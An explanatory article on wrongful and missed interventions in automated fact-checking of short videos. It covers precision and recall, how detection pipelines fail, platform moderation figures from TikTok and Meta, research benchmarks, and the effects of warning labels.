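# Wrongful and missed interventions in automated fact-checking of short videos: setting, measuring and appealing errors

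## Two ways to be wrong about a video

Automated fact-checking of short videos uses AI systems to find false claims in clips on platforms such as TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. When a system finds one, the platform may attach a label, show the video to fewer people or take it down. The systems make two kinds of mistake, acting against videos that broke no rule and missing videos that did.

Suppose a doctor posts a forty-second video about Covid vaccines. It opens with a claim the doctor often hears from patients, that the vaccine doesn't work because most people in hospital with Covid have had it. The rest of the video explains why that conclusion doesn't follow. The platform's system detects the claim but misses the correction, and removes the video. Another user posts a video making the same claim without the correction, and it stays up and gathers views.

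The pair is fictional, but each example resembles a real case. Katrine Wallace, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, made a TikTok very like the doctor's in 2021, about Covid cases among vaccinated people in Israel. HuffPost's *Meet The Medical Experts Debunking Covid Misinformation On TikTok* describes the video and mentions no action against it. In August 2021, YouTube penalised the channel of a scientist who streams as Scientist Mel over a two-hour stream debunking anti-vaccine claims. YouTube rejected her appeal and restored the video only after her complaint drew attention on Twitter, as Techdirt recounted in *Impossibility Of Content Moderation* (2021). Techdirt guessed that a hurried reviewer had skimmed the stream, so a person may have made the mistake.

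The role of automation is clearer on TikTok. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact posted a video in which a staff member gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour", told the charity that automated systems had identified the violation, and rejected its appeal. By April 2026 TikTok had restored the video and conceded a moderation error, according to an update to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*. As an example of the opposite error, Courthouse News reported on an AI-generated TikTok video about the war in Ukraine that put a fake voiceover on a real news broadcast. An independent dispute body concluded that the video broke TikTok's misinformation rules and said it was still online weeks later.

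### Ten thousand videos

A false positive is an intervention against a video that did not break the rule applied to it. A false negative is a video that broke the rule and received no intervention. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), uses the same terms and adds two other kinds of error. The first is choosing the wrong action or citing the wrong policy. The second is a technical fault, where a bug or missing information causes a sound decision to produce the wrong result.

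The other terms are easiest to learn from an example, with made-up numbers that describe a good classifier. Of 10,000 new videos, 100 break a platform's misinformation rule. The system examines all 10,000, acts on 90 of the 100 violations, and leaves alone 99% of the videos that break no rule.

| | System acts | System leaves alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video breaks the rule | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
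| Video breaks no rule | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, the share of videos that break the rule, is 1% here. Recall is the share of rule-breaking videos that received an intervention, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of interventions that were correct, which is 90 out of 189, or just under 48%. More than half of the system's interventions are therefore wrong, even though it leaves 99% of innocent videos alone.

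Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, does not show this. The system made 9,891 correct decisions out of 10,000, an accuracy of 98.9%. A system that never acted against any video would have an accuracy of 99.0% and a recall of zero.

The low precision comes from the size of the innocent group. Call the share of innocent videos that the system wrongly acts on its false alarm rate. Then:

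precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

A system's precision depends on how many videos break the rule, even when its recall and false alarm rate stay the same. With 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, a system that checks 10,000 videos makes 900 correct interventions and 90 wrongful ones if one video in ten breaks the rule, so its precision is 91%. If one in a thousand does, it makes 9 correct interventions and about 100 wrongful ones, and precision falls to 8%.

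This is the base rate fallacy, which Wallace was explaining to viewers. When nearly everyone is vaccinated, vaccinated people can fill most of the hospital beds even though each has a lower risk, because there are so many of them. Innocent videos outnumber violations in the same way, so even a small error rate produces many errors. A platform can reduce the problem by checking only videos that users have reported, since violations are presumably more common there, but then it never checks the rest. TikTok checks more broadly. It told Rappler in 2024 that content on the platform goes through a machine review.

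A classifier usually estimates the probability that a video breaks the rule, and the system acts when that probability is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful interventions but misses more violations. With a higher threshold, the system in the table might act on only 60 of the violations and 10 of the innocent videos. Precision would rise to 86% and recall would fall to 60%, leaving 40 violations online instead of 10. TikTok told Rappler that its system either removes a suspected violation automatically or flags it for staff to review, and that a video is reviewed again if it becomes popular or users report it. That looks like at least two thresholds, although TikTok did not describe it that way.

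Published prevalence figures can count views instead of videos, and the two can give very different results. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found TikTok accounts featuring AI-generated doctors. The two most popular videos on one account had drawn more than 14 million views. Missing two such videos barely changes a count of videos but greatly changes a count of views.

Recall is also easy to confuse with a figure that TikTok publishes. In the third quarter of 2025, 99.3% of the violating content that TikTok removed came down before anyone reported it, as Science Feedback correctly explains. Full Fact misread this figure as the share of all violating content that TikTok removes. A system that caught only 10 of the 100 violations in the table, all before any user reported them, would score 100% on TikTok's measure and 10% on recall.

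### A false claim and a broken rule

Whether a claim is false and whether a video breaks a rule are separate questions, but public arguments about moderation often confuse them. TikTok removes misinformation only if it could cause harm. Its 2020 guidelines, which Daily Dot quoted at the time, referred to misinformation that could harm "an individual's health or wider public safety". The claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon is false, but a video making it does not break the rule, so leaving it up is not a false negative.

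YouTube applies a different standard. In a comparison of platforms' health policies, EU DisinfoLab (2023), a non-profit that studies disinformation, noted that YouTube disclaimed any judgement on the accuracy of individual videos. YouTube's medical rules covered material that promoted dangerous remedies or contradicted expert consensus or health authorities' guidance. A reviewer applying that rule compares the video with official guidance, which is usually accurate but occasionally wrong.

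A video can also break a rule even if its claims are true. After Science Feedback sent TikTok its list of AI-generated doctors, TikTok replied that it had removed the accounts that violated its rule against impersonation. That rule applies whether or not the fake doctor's advice is sound.

The vaccine pair shows that the questions can have different answers within a single clip. In both videos, the hospital numbers may be correct and the conclusion is false, but only one speaker endorses that conclusion. A system that matches phrases against a list of known myths would treat the two videos alike, and a reviewer who checked only the numbers would clear both.

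People can disagree about what a rule covers. TikTok left up a video that called climate change a "hoax", and in July 2025 a dispute body named User Rights ruled that the video broke TikTok's misinformation policy, as Gript reported. TikTok's count of its own errors would not have included that video until User Rights applied the rule differently. Outside researchers who search a platform for false videos and count those still online are measuring how much falsehood is there. That is worth knowing, but it is not a count of false negatives unless each video also broke a rule.

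### Label, limit on reach, removal

The mildest of the three interventions is a label, which leaves the video where it is and adds a warning or a banner that links to reliable information. A limit on reach leaves the video online but keeps it out of recommendations, as when TikTok makes a video ineligible for its For You feed, the stream of suggested clips users see when they open the app. Removal takes the video down. Platforms combine these differently. In EU DisinfoLab's comparison, Instagram used informational labels and reduced distribution, YouTube took borderline videos out of recommendations, and TikTok attached warning labels through its fact-checking partners. Instagram and YouTube also gave strikes, which count against the whole account.

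Each intervention has its own rule, so labelling a video can be correct even when removing the video would be a false positive. Some label rules don't depend on whether the video is false. TikTok once committed to putting an information banner on every video about Covid vaccines, accurate or not. In *Tags, Flags & Banners*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, O’Connor (2021) reviewed 6,241 such videos and found no banner on 3,608 of them. The system's recall was therefore 42%, although the rule required it only to recognise the subject.

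The case of Professor Taylor-Robinson, a British academic, involves two of the categories. Someone had used AI to fake videos of him endorsing health products. When his university reported them, TikTok said it had found no violations. He and his children then reported the posts themselves, and a couple of days later TikTok replied that the videos did break its guidelines. It kept them out of recommendations but, at that stage, left them online, as Full Fact's *Revealed* recounts. TikTok's first decision was a false negative, but strictly speaking the second was not, because TikTok had now intervened. Anyone who thinks TikTok should have removed the videos would say it chose the wrong action, which is TSPA's third category of error.

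### The EU rules and the scale of the decisions

Much of the available data on these errors comes from the European Union, because its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to hear appeals, report error rates and undergo audits. For each restriction, the platform must also send the user a statement of reasons that gives the ground for the decision, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Platforms file these statements in a public database. One entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) for a TikTok removal in May, gives the ground as "content incompatible with terms and conditions" and cites TikTok's own rule on harassment.

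The DSA also provides for independent bodies that hear disputes between users and platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, heard disputes about both kinds of error in the year to March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 52% of disputes over removed content and 63% of disputes over content left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). These figures cover only decisions that someone contested.

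The EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation is a narrower instrument. It began as a voluntary code of practice, and its signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, along with fact-checkers, researchers and advertising bodies. Since 1 July 2025 it has counted as a code of conduct under the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), signatories that run platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU report every six months and undergo an independent audit every year, and regulators use the Code as a benchmark for judging DSA compliance. Signatories still choose which measures to accept. The advertising chapter of TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), for example, lists several that the company did not accept.

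TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to its DSA figures as reported by Social Media Today. If 1% of those roughly 98 million automated removals were wrong, nearly a million would be false positives.

Over the same years TikTok cut its moderation staff. In October 2024 it reported that 6,354 people had moderated its EU content in the first half of that year, compared with 6,287 at the end of 2023, according to Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. The latest count is 3,738, about 41% lower than in the first half of 2024, despite a rise of 64 since the second half of 2025. The pattern extends beyond Europe. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to Elton (2026), in *TikTok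 is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

The EU total is hard to compare with earlier ones. TikTok (2025) reported around 27.8 million removals under its Community Guidelines for the first half of 2025. Global Dating Insights noted that TikTok's next count included live streams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. The 104 million therefore probably covers more than videos, and much of the apparent growth may come from the wider definition.

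These removal and staffing figures also cover every rule TikTok has, from nudity to fraud, and misinformation can be a tiny part of the total. According to Media Matters' *TikTok's massive COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation failure*, TikTok removed 89 million videos in the second half of 2020, at the height of the pandemic, but only 51,000 of them, or about one in 1,750, for Covid misinformation. TikTok's reporting under the Code does count misinformation separately for ads, and it lists only 2,044 removed across the EU in the second half of 2025.

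## How a system checks a claim in a short video

Misinformation is one of the hardest kinds of violation to detect automatically. An image model can find nudity in the frames of a video, but the evidence that a claim is false usually lies outside the video. To check a claim, a system first converts the video into text and images and picks out the claim. It then compares the claim with those that fact-checkers have already rated, searches for evidence if nothing matches, and produces a score. The platform then acts automatically, passes the video to a person, or leaves it alone.

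Platforms publish little technical detail about these steps, but academic groups describe their own systems at length. The platforms' systems are probably similar in outline. A system can make a mistake at any of these steps when it checks the doctor's forty-second video, which repeats a false claim about Covid vaccines and then explains why it is wrong.

### Turning the video into text and images

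Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice*, describe SIEVE, a research system that finds the cuts between shots and divides the video into segments, usually ten at most. For each segment, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a text recogniser extracts any on-screen text, and an image model selects a few frames.

Errors at this step carry through to the verdict. If the transcript drops the word "not" from the doctor's correction, the correction becomes an endorsement, which can produce a false positive. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, so satire can look like a sincere false claim.

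Systems usually examine only a sample of a video's frames. FakeMark, the system presented by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation*, takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each video. In a forty-second clip that is one frame every two and a half seconds, so it can miss a caption that appears for one second. Missing a caption that reads "this is false" is likely to produce a false positive, while missing one that contains the false claim is likely to produce a false negative.

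TikTok compares the audio of new videos with a bank of sounds from earlier violations, looking for modified copies as well as exact ones. But users often build videos around other people's clips, and a video that plays a false one to debunk it has the same soundtrack, so it may be matched too.

### Picking out the claim

The system next has to find a checkable statement. TikTok uses multimodal large language models, which handle images as well as text, to extract specific claims from videos. Moderators then assess a claim themselves or send it to a fact-checking partner.

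The doctor's video contains at least two claims, that the vaccine doesn't work and that the hospital figures don't show this. A system that extracts only the first will treat the doctor as spreading that claim. If it extracts only the hospital figures from the other user's video, it will miss the false conclusion. The false part can also be short, and it generally took up less than half of the video in the false videos that Yang and colleagues collected.

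To illustrate SIEVE, Zhao and colleagues use a post about a woman breastfeeding a cat on a plane. One line of on-screen text announces the event, and another says it "was all a staging shot in a studio". Together the two lines are enough to reject the claim, but not to determine whether the video is spreading or correcting it. A video that displays the second line may well be a correction, but SIEVE outputs only "fake" or "real", so it can't express the difference.

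Some videos imply a false claim without stating it. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protest clip from which an editor has cut the incident that started the violence, so what follows looks unprovoked. Every frame is authentic and nobody in the clip says anything false, so a system that checks sentences will miss the false claim.

Research tests often skip the step of deciding whether a video makes a checkable claim. *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew its test collection from six platforms and kept only videos that contained verifiable claims. A live system also has to process jokes, opinions and predictions, and any that it mistakes for factual claims can become false positives.

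### Looking for an earlier fact-check

The easiest way to check a claim is to find an existing fact-check of it. TikTok gives its moderators a repository of earlier fact-checks for this purpose. Software can also search for matches by comparing either the wording of the claim or the video's footage and sound.

A common method converts each sentence or picture into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. In *VERITAS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) used this method to remove duplicate media from a collection of fact-checked claims, counting two items as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. A lower cut-off finds more altered copies but also more items that look similar but aren't copies.

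Similar wording doesn't imply the same message. A fact-check of the vaccine claim will match the doctor's video as well as the other user's.

Old footage with a new caption causes both wrongful and missed interventions. Suppose a fact-checker rates a flood video false because its caption names the wrong city. If a broadcaster later shows the same footage with the right place and date, a system that matches footage will wrongly flag the broadcaster's video. If someone else then attributes the flood to a third city, a system that matches the wording of claims will find no earlier fact-check and let the video through.

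Ratings also go out of date. A claim that a bridge has reopened may be false when a fact-checker rates it and true a week later. If the platform keeps applying the old rating, it will flag accurate videos, which are false positives. If the claim was rated true and the bridge has since closed again, the system will clear videos that are now wrong. Rothermel and colleagues record the date of each claim, which at least makes it possible to detect such cases.

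Public databases of fact-checks also often lack a link to the original post. Rothermel and colleagues gathered about 398,000 fact-checks in ClaimReview, a standard format publishers use to tag their articles, and only 13.3% gave the address of the post where the claim appeared. For the rest, a matching system would have to start from the fact-checker's wording or extract the original from the article. Platforms that pay fact-checkers avoid this problem because the fact-checker rates the video itself inside the platform's own tool.

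### Searching for evidence on a new claim

When no earlier fact-check fits, the system has to investigate the claim itself. FakeAgent, a system built by Zeng and colleagues, splits this work among several language-model prompts. The first prompts look for signs of AI generation, mismatches between words and pictures, and faulty reasoning. A planner then estimates how confident the system should be. If confidence is low, a retriever uses the video's title or other key text to search news sources and Wikipedia, and another prompt picks out the relevant passages. The final prompt assesses all the findings and gives a verdict with an explanation.

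This design saves effort, but the planner is its weak point, because a model that is confident but wrong never runs the search that might have corrected it. The search can fail too. Yu and colleagues warn that a query based on a false video's own story may return more of the same misinformation. Their system instead looks for other footage of the event, compares it with the suspect video and refines the query until the evidence seems sufficient or it reaches the limit on search rounds. But the models they tested still often focused on irrelevant details or stopped searching too early.

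True videos can be hard to verify because often no single piece of evidence confirms a true claim, whereas one contradiction can refute a false one. Zhao and colleagues trained SIEVE with a reward for gathering varied evidence, partly because a true video may contain no decisive clue. Without such a reward, a system can learn to stop gathering evidence as soon as it finds something that looks suspicious, or as soon as it fails to find anything suspicious.

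Claims about new events are even harder to check because little reliable evidence exists in the first hours. Rothermel and colleagues found that fact-checking systems did worse on claims published after their models' training cutoff. Some of the higher scores on older claims may therefore come from published verdicts in the training data. Platforms most need help with new claims, but a model may reject a true report of a recent event because it contradicts outdated information.

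### From a score to an action

The final output may be a single number or a simple label, but the question has several parts. Rothermel and colleagues separate four:

- whether the picture or video is authentic
- whether the post presents it in its true context
- whether the claim is true
- whether missing context leaves a false impression

Each part gets a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means not enough information. The overall score is the lowest of the last three scores. Authenticity doesn't directly affect the overall score, so an AI-generated picture with an honest caption can pass, and real flood footage labelled with the wrong city fails on context.

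A platform needs these distinctions because it applies different rules to each case. TikTok removes footage of an old attack that a user presents as current, since it could cause panic. If a user passes off a concert crowd as a political protest, TikTok leaves the video online but makes it ineligible for the For You feed. A platform cannot work out which rule applies from a single "fake" score, so even a system that correctly spots misused footage can lead to the wrong action.

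The score then determines whether the system acts automatically, sends the video to human review or does nothing. A video that breaks a rule but gets through is a false negative unless a later review catches it. Human reviewers correct some errors but introduce others. For example, a moderator who watches only the first ten seconds of the doctor's video will make the same mistake as a crude matching system.

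### How one rating reaches many videos

In a fact-checking programme, a platform pays independent fact-checkers to rate content and acts on their ratings. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its programme in its July to December 2025 report under the European Commission's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Meta's European fact-checking partners need certification from the International Fact-Checking Network or the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Their ratings include False, Altered, Partly False and Missing Context, as well as separate ratings for satire and true content.

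A rating affects more than the post the fact-checker examined. Meta puts a notice on that post and uses software to find identical and near-identical content, which gets the notice too. It warns people who are about to share the post and notifies those who already have. The notice also appears when someone shares the post in Messenger. Accounts that repeatedly share content rated False or Altered, or near-identical copies of it, lose reach for everything they post.

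In those six months, users in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) viewed over 17 million items on Facebook and over 280,000 on Instagram that carried fact-check notices. Fact-checkers could not have examined 17 million posts individually in that time, so matching must account for nearly all of them.

Matching spreads wrong ratings as efficiently as correct ones. Suppose that fact-checkers issue 100 ratings and get 98 right. Each correct rating spreads to 100 copies, but the two wrong ones concern popular videos and spread to 5,000 copies each. The platform then acts correctly on 9,800 copies and wrongly on 10,000, so the precision of its interventions is below 50% even though 98% of the ratings were right. If every rating had spread equally, precision would have stayed at 98%. The wrongful interventions would also cluster on two subjects, and people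 who post about those subjects would see a system that is nearly always wrong.

A correct rating can also cause errors if the system matches videos loosely. Suppose 1,000 videos contain the same false clip, and in 50 of them someone plays it to debunk it. A system that matches the footage will flag all 50. A stricter match, limited to near-exact copies, would spare most of the debunkers but miss cropped, mirrored or dubbed copies. Meta's wording, "almost exactly the same", suggests a strict match, which would make missed copies the more common error. Withdrawing a wrong rating should clear all the copies at once, if the platform records which rating led to each intervention.

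Meta publishes no error rate for its matching. The closest figures are for content in the EEA that Meta demoted (showed to fewer people) as "likely misinformation".

| July to December 2025 | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Items demoted | over 7.2 million | over 38,000 |
| Demotions appealed | over 120,000 | over 2,900 |
| Items restored after appeal | 11,823 | 275 |

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the platform reversed, was a little under 10% on both services. Restored items came to about 0.16% of all Facebook demotions and 0.7% of Instagram's. Neither percentage is an error rate, because users appealed fewer than 2% of the Facebook demotions, and the rest could be mostly right or contain many mistakes that nobody contested. The figures also cover posts of every kind and don't separate content that a fact-checker rated from content that software matched.

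A wrong demotion can last for days or weeks. The median wait for a decision on a Facebook appeal was around 130 hours (more than five days) in most countries and 1,551 hours (about nine weeks) in Italy.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending the programme in the United States, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Community notes replaced it there. Users write these notes, and a note appears on a post only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The programme continued in the EU, where Meta's report lists partners for every member state except Malta. Meta says it will keep the European arrangements under review as it introduces community notes. It also plans to extend the notes to sixteen Latin American countries, according to Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*.

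### TikTok's mix of machines and people

TikTok says that misinformation needs more context than other violations. It reserves automatic removal for clear-cut cases, giving nudity and youth safety as examples, and sends suspected misinformation to specially trained moderators. They can consult the repository of checked claims or send the video to a fact-checking partner. TikTok has 13 fact-checking partners in Europe, covering 23 official languages of the EEA.

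TikTok's fact-checking partners work through a queue of videos and may call sources, consult public data or authenticate footage before rating each one. TikTok's moderators then decide what to do with the video. The fact-checker judges whether the claim is true and the moderator judges whether the video breaks a rule, so either can be right while the other is wrong.

TikTok keeps a video out of the For You feed while a fact-checker examines a potentially very harmful claim in it, so the video can lose viewers before anyone reaches a verdict. If the claim turns out to be true, the creator has lost viewers over an accurate video, although this is not strictly a false positive because the rule covers videos under review. When the fact-checker cannot confirm or refute the claim, TikTok may attach an "unverified" label, tell the creator and leave the video ineligible for recommendation.

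In the EU, from July to December 2025, TikTok took the following actions:

| Action | Videos |
|---|---|
| Removed under the misinformation policy | 218,163 |
| Made ineligible for the For You feed under the misinformation policy | 298,007 |
| Labelled as unverified | 9,115 |

Limits on reach were more common than removals, and labels were rare. The last two rows probably overlap, because a labelled video normally also becomes ineligible. The table leaves out some false videos that TikTok counts under other policies. TikTok removed 170,680 videos under its rules on edited and AI-generated media, which cover content including fake news reports and invented crises, and 26,615 under its rules on elections and civic processes.

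Fact-checkers reviewed few of the videos that TikTok removed for misinformation. TikTok's fact-checking partners reviewed 13,072 videos in the EU, and their assessments led directly to 1,589 removals, or 0.7% of all removals under the misinformation policy. TikTok attributes the other removals to its policy guidelines and known misinformation trends. In Romania, the partners reviewed 308 videos while TikTok removed 28,743. They reviewed one video in Malta and one in Luxembourg.

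TikTok, like Meta, applies a small number of expert verdicts to a large number of videos, but at TikTok people do part of the matching. TikTok turns earlier fact-checks into guidelines for its moderators, who apply them whatever language the original claim was in. A mistaken or outdated fact-check can therefore affect videos in countries where no fact-checker has looked at the claim. But a moderator may notice that the doctor is quoting a myth to correct it, which software could miss.

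TikTok's misinformation counts don't separate automatic removals from those that a person confirmed, so it is unclear how often a moderator gets that chance. TikTok removed 82% of the videos before anyone had viewed them and 90% within 24 hours. That leaves little time for original research and suggests that the system or the moderator usually recognised something familiar. TikTok might even treat an exact copy of a video it had already removed as clear-cut and remove it automatically, since nudity and youth safety are only examples of clear-cut cases.

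Machines and people therefore both contribute to errors. When TikTok wrongly removes a video, the cause may be a bad transcript, a loose match, a fact-checker's mistake or a moderator's haste. Misses have just as many possible causes. EU users had viewed the videos that TikTok removed under its misinformation policy about 459 million times before removal, so a video that the first check misses can reach many people.

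### What test scores show

Researchers compare detection systems on benchmarks, which are shared collections of examples with known answers. These tests measure whether a system can recognise false content, not whether it applies a platform's rules correctly.

One of the hardest tests is EVID-Bench, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026. It contains 222 manipulated videos, most made by nine professional editors and the rest with AI tools. The researchers kept a video only if two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to detect the manipulation without outside evidence. A system being tested has to search the web for related footage and explain the three to five false points in each video.

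GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models tested, finding 61% of the false points and giving a complete explanation for 43% of the videos. It found 99% of the points in videos that combined real footage to exaggerate or play down an event, but between 11% and 17% on the three types of AI-generated change, such as a swapped face. Because the researchers selected videos that had already fooled GPT-5.5, these scores probably understate how well it would do on ordinary fakes. Every video in the set is manipulated, so the test doesn't measure false positives.

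WildFakeBench, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, has 10,107 short videos, of which 4,122 contain misinformation and 5,985 don't. At least three annotators examined each video, and all had to agree on its label. The researchers left out the 1.3% they could not confidently classify. That makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous cases on which a live system is most likely to fail.

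The two kinds of error are easiest to separate in Yang and colleagues' test. Their GroundLie360 collection has 2,044 videos that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined, 995 true and 1,049 false. The best system, FakingRecipe, had precision and recall of about 75% after training on part of the collection. FakeMark, which had no such training, had 68% precision and 53% recall, so it caught about 554 of the false videos, missed 495 and wrongly flagged 263 of the true ones.

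FakeMark's errors also varied with the type of falsehood. It was right 62% of the time when it flagged a false title, but only 6% of the time when it flagged a misleading cut or reordering, and it still missed two thirds of the real cases of such edits. An ordinary edit looks much like a deceptive one when a system has only sampled frames to check.

These precision figures would not carry over to a platform, because about half of the videos in the collection are false. FakeMark flagged 26% of the true videos. If it had the same recall and false alarm rate on 10,000 new videos, of which 100 were false, it would catch about 53 of the false videos and wrongly flag about 2,600 true ones. Its precision would fall from 68% to 2%.

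The real figure might be much better, because most true videos on a platform are about cooking, football or pets, and these are easier to clear than a true video strange enough for Snopes to investigate. But the benchmark contains no sample of ordinary videos, so it cannot be used to measure the difference.

True claims are scarce in this research because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look false. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of fact-checks yielded a claim that was true and fairly presented. To balance their benchmark of 25,000 claims, they had language models rewrite false claims into correct ones, and kept about 17,000 of the results. A system's false positives on that test are therefore mostly mistakes about sentences that language models wrote. To measure its precision on a live platform, someone would have to run it on a random sample of real uploads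 and check the videos it flagged. Measuring recall would also require checking the videos it did not flag.

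## What each kind of error costs

Precision and recall give every mistake the same weight, but different mistakes harm different people. If a platform leaves up the video claiming that Covid vaccines don't work, it harms viewers who believe the claim and anyone they infect, including people who have never opened the app. Leaving a video up can also harm the person shown in it, as with the faked videos of Professor Taylor-Robinson.

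If the platform removes the doctor's correction instead, the doctor loses the audience and any income from the video, and may get a strike. Viewers lose an explanation they could have used. If they notice that labels and removals are often wrong, they may take later ones less seriously. TikTok notifies a creator of a removal within minutes, and the creator can complain. A viewer who believed a false video may never find out, so complaints are a poor guide to which error does more harm.

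A miss causes only the harm that the intervention would have prevented. Removing a false video before anyone sees it prevents nearly all the harm it could do on that platform. A label leaves the video in front of viewers, so it helps only if it changes what they believe or share. Labels are the easiest intervention to study, because a researcher can attach one to a post without a platform's help.

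### What a correct label prevents

Most of the research concerns text and still images. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed experiments in which people saw a warning alongside a false post, and concluded that warnings make people less likely to believe and share such posts. This generally held across party lines, though the size of the effect depended on the label and the content. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Some participants saw true and false news posts without labels, and others saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers.

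The design of the label seems to matter a good deal. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with American online workers. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, and some saw Facebook's original warning, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perceived accuracy of the headlines with warnings was 0.187, compared with 0.220 among people who saw no warnings. In the second, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines. Printing the word FALSE in red across the picture cut the proportion of false headlines that people would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%. Part of the difference between the two results may come from asking about sharing instead of accuracy.

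A more recent trial included a label that named AI as its source. In *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, showed 6,000 adults a mock social media feed with ten true posts and five false ones. Participants said whether each post was true and how confident they were. A confident wrong answer scored 0 and a confident right one scored 100.

| Help that participants received | Average score |
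|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| Crowdsourced notes on false posts | 66.5 |
| Fact-checker labels on false posts | 68.0 |
| AI labels on false posts | 68.7 |
| A short quiz on spotting falsehoods | 70.0 |
| The quiz, a reminder and fact-checker labels | 70.8 |

The gain from crowdsourced notes was too small to rule out chance. AI and fact-checker labels did about equally well, but each of the label-only groups had fewer than 160 people, so the trial could not reliably show whether one worked better. The quiz did at least as well as any label alone, and it cannot mislabel a video because it doesn't judge individual videos. But participants took it just before seeing the feed and earned a small bonus for each correct answer, unlike people using TikTok normally.

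The labels in Ofcom's trial were always correct, so the trial didn't measure the effect of a wrong one. On average, none of the tools significantly reduced people's ability to recognise true posts, although the best combination lowered scores on some individual true posts.

Warnings have not helped in every experiment. Bingbing Zhang, a journalism researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two types of Twitter warning on a false post about immigration. Neither directly reduced the post's credibility or people's intention to share it. The benefit can also fade. In one experiment, participants' belief in false articles they had seen with warnings was high again two weeks later.

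### TikTok's share-cancel rate

The most direct evidence for short videos comes from TikTok, which shows a prompt asking users to reconsider when they try to share a video that carries its "unverified" banner. TikTok reports that 31.26% of EU users who saw the prompt in the second half of 2025 did not share the video. National figures ranged from 25.89% in Croatia to 36.23% in Spain.

The prompt may have cut sharing by less than 31%, because some people would have changed their minds without it. TikTok gives no figure for people who tried to share the same videos without seeing a prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown. Suppose 1,000 people tap the share button and see the prompt, and 313 of them give up. If 200 would have given up anyway, the prompt reduced shares from 800 to 687, a fall of 14%. If only 20 would have, it reduced them from 980 to 687, a fall of 30%. The 31% rate could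 also understate the effect of the label as a whole, since the banner may deter some people before they tap the share button.

David Rand told Quartz that if 5% of people click on a piece of misinformation on Facebook, that isn't necessarily a success, because few people click on anything in their feed.

In 2021 Gina Hernandez, a product manager at TikTok, reported that in a test of the feature viewers shared flagged videos at a 24% lower rate and liked them 7% less. Irrational Labs, the consultancy that helped design the prompt, reports in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* that the 24% came from a comparison with a control group. Both companies had an interest in a good result, but the control group makes 24% a better estimate of the effect than 31.26%.

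Neither figure measures how much harm the prompt prevented. The prompt appears on videos whose claims fact-checkers could neither confirm nor refute. Some of those claims presumably turn out to be true, and the prompt does harm when it leads people to cancel sharing them.

### Falsehoods without a label

When a platform labels some false videos, the ones it misses may become more convincing. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect, and they showed that it can follow from sensible reasoning. Suppose a viewer thinks that fact-checkers examine a fraction *c* of all posts and get a fraction *e* of their verdicts wrong. A true post then escapes a warning with probability 1 − *ce*, and a false one with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *e*). For a post without a warning:

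odds that it is true = earlier odds × (1 − *ce*) ÷ (1 − *c*(1 − *e*))

As long as fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, the absence of a flag is evidence that a post is true. An undecided viewer who thinks fact-checkers examine half of all posts and make no mistakes should raise their estimate of the chance that an unflagged post is true from 50% to 67%. If the viewer thinks fact-checkers examine only one post in a hundred, the estimate should rise only to 50.3%.

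Both of the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues found the effect. In the first it was tiny, with the perceived accuracy of unlabelled false headlines rising from 0.220 to 0.229. In the second, a third group saw TRUE stamps as well as FALSE ones. These are the percentages of headlines that participants would consider sharing:

| Type of headline | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
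|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Among participants who saw only FALSE stamps, 38.3% believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding TRUE stamps reduced this to 16.0% and removed the implied truth effect. But it also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, so some of the harm shifted to accurate posts that nobody had checked.

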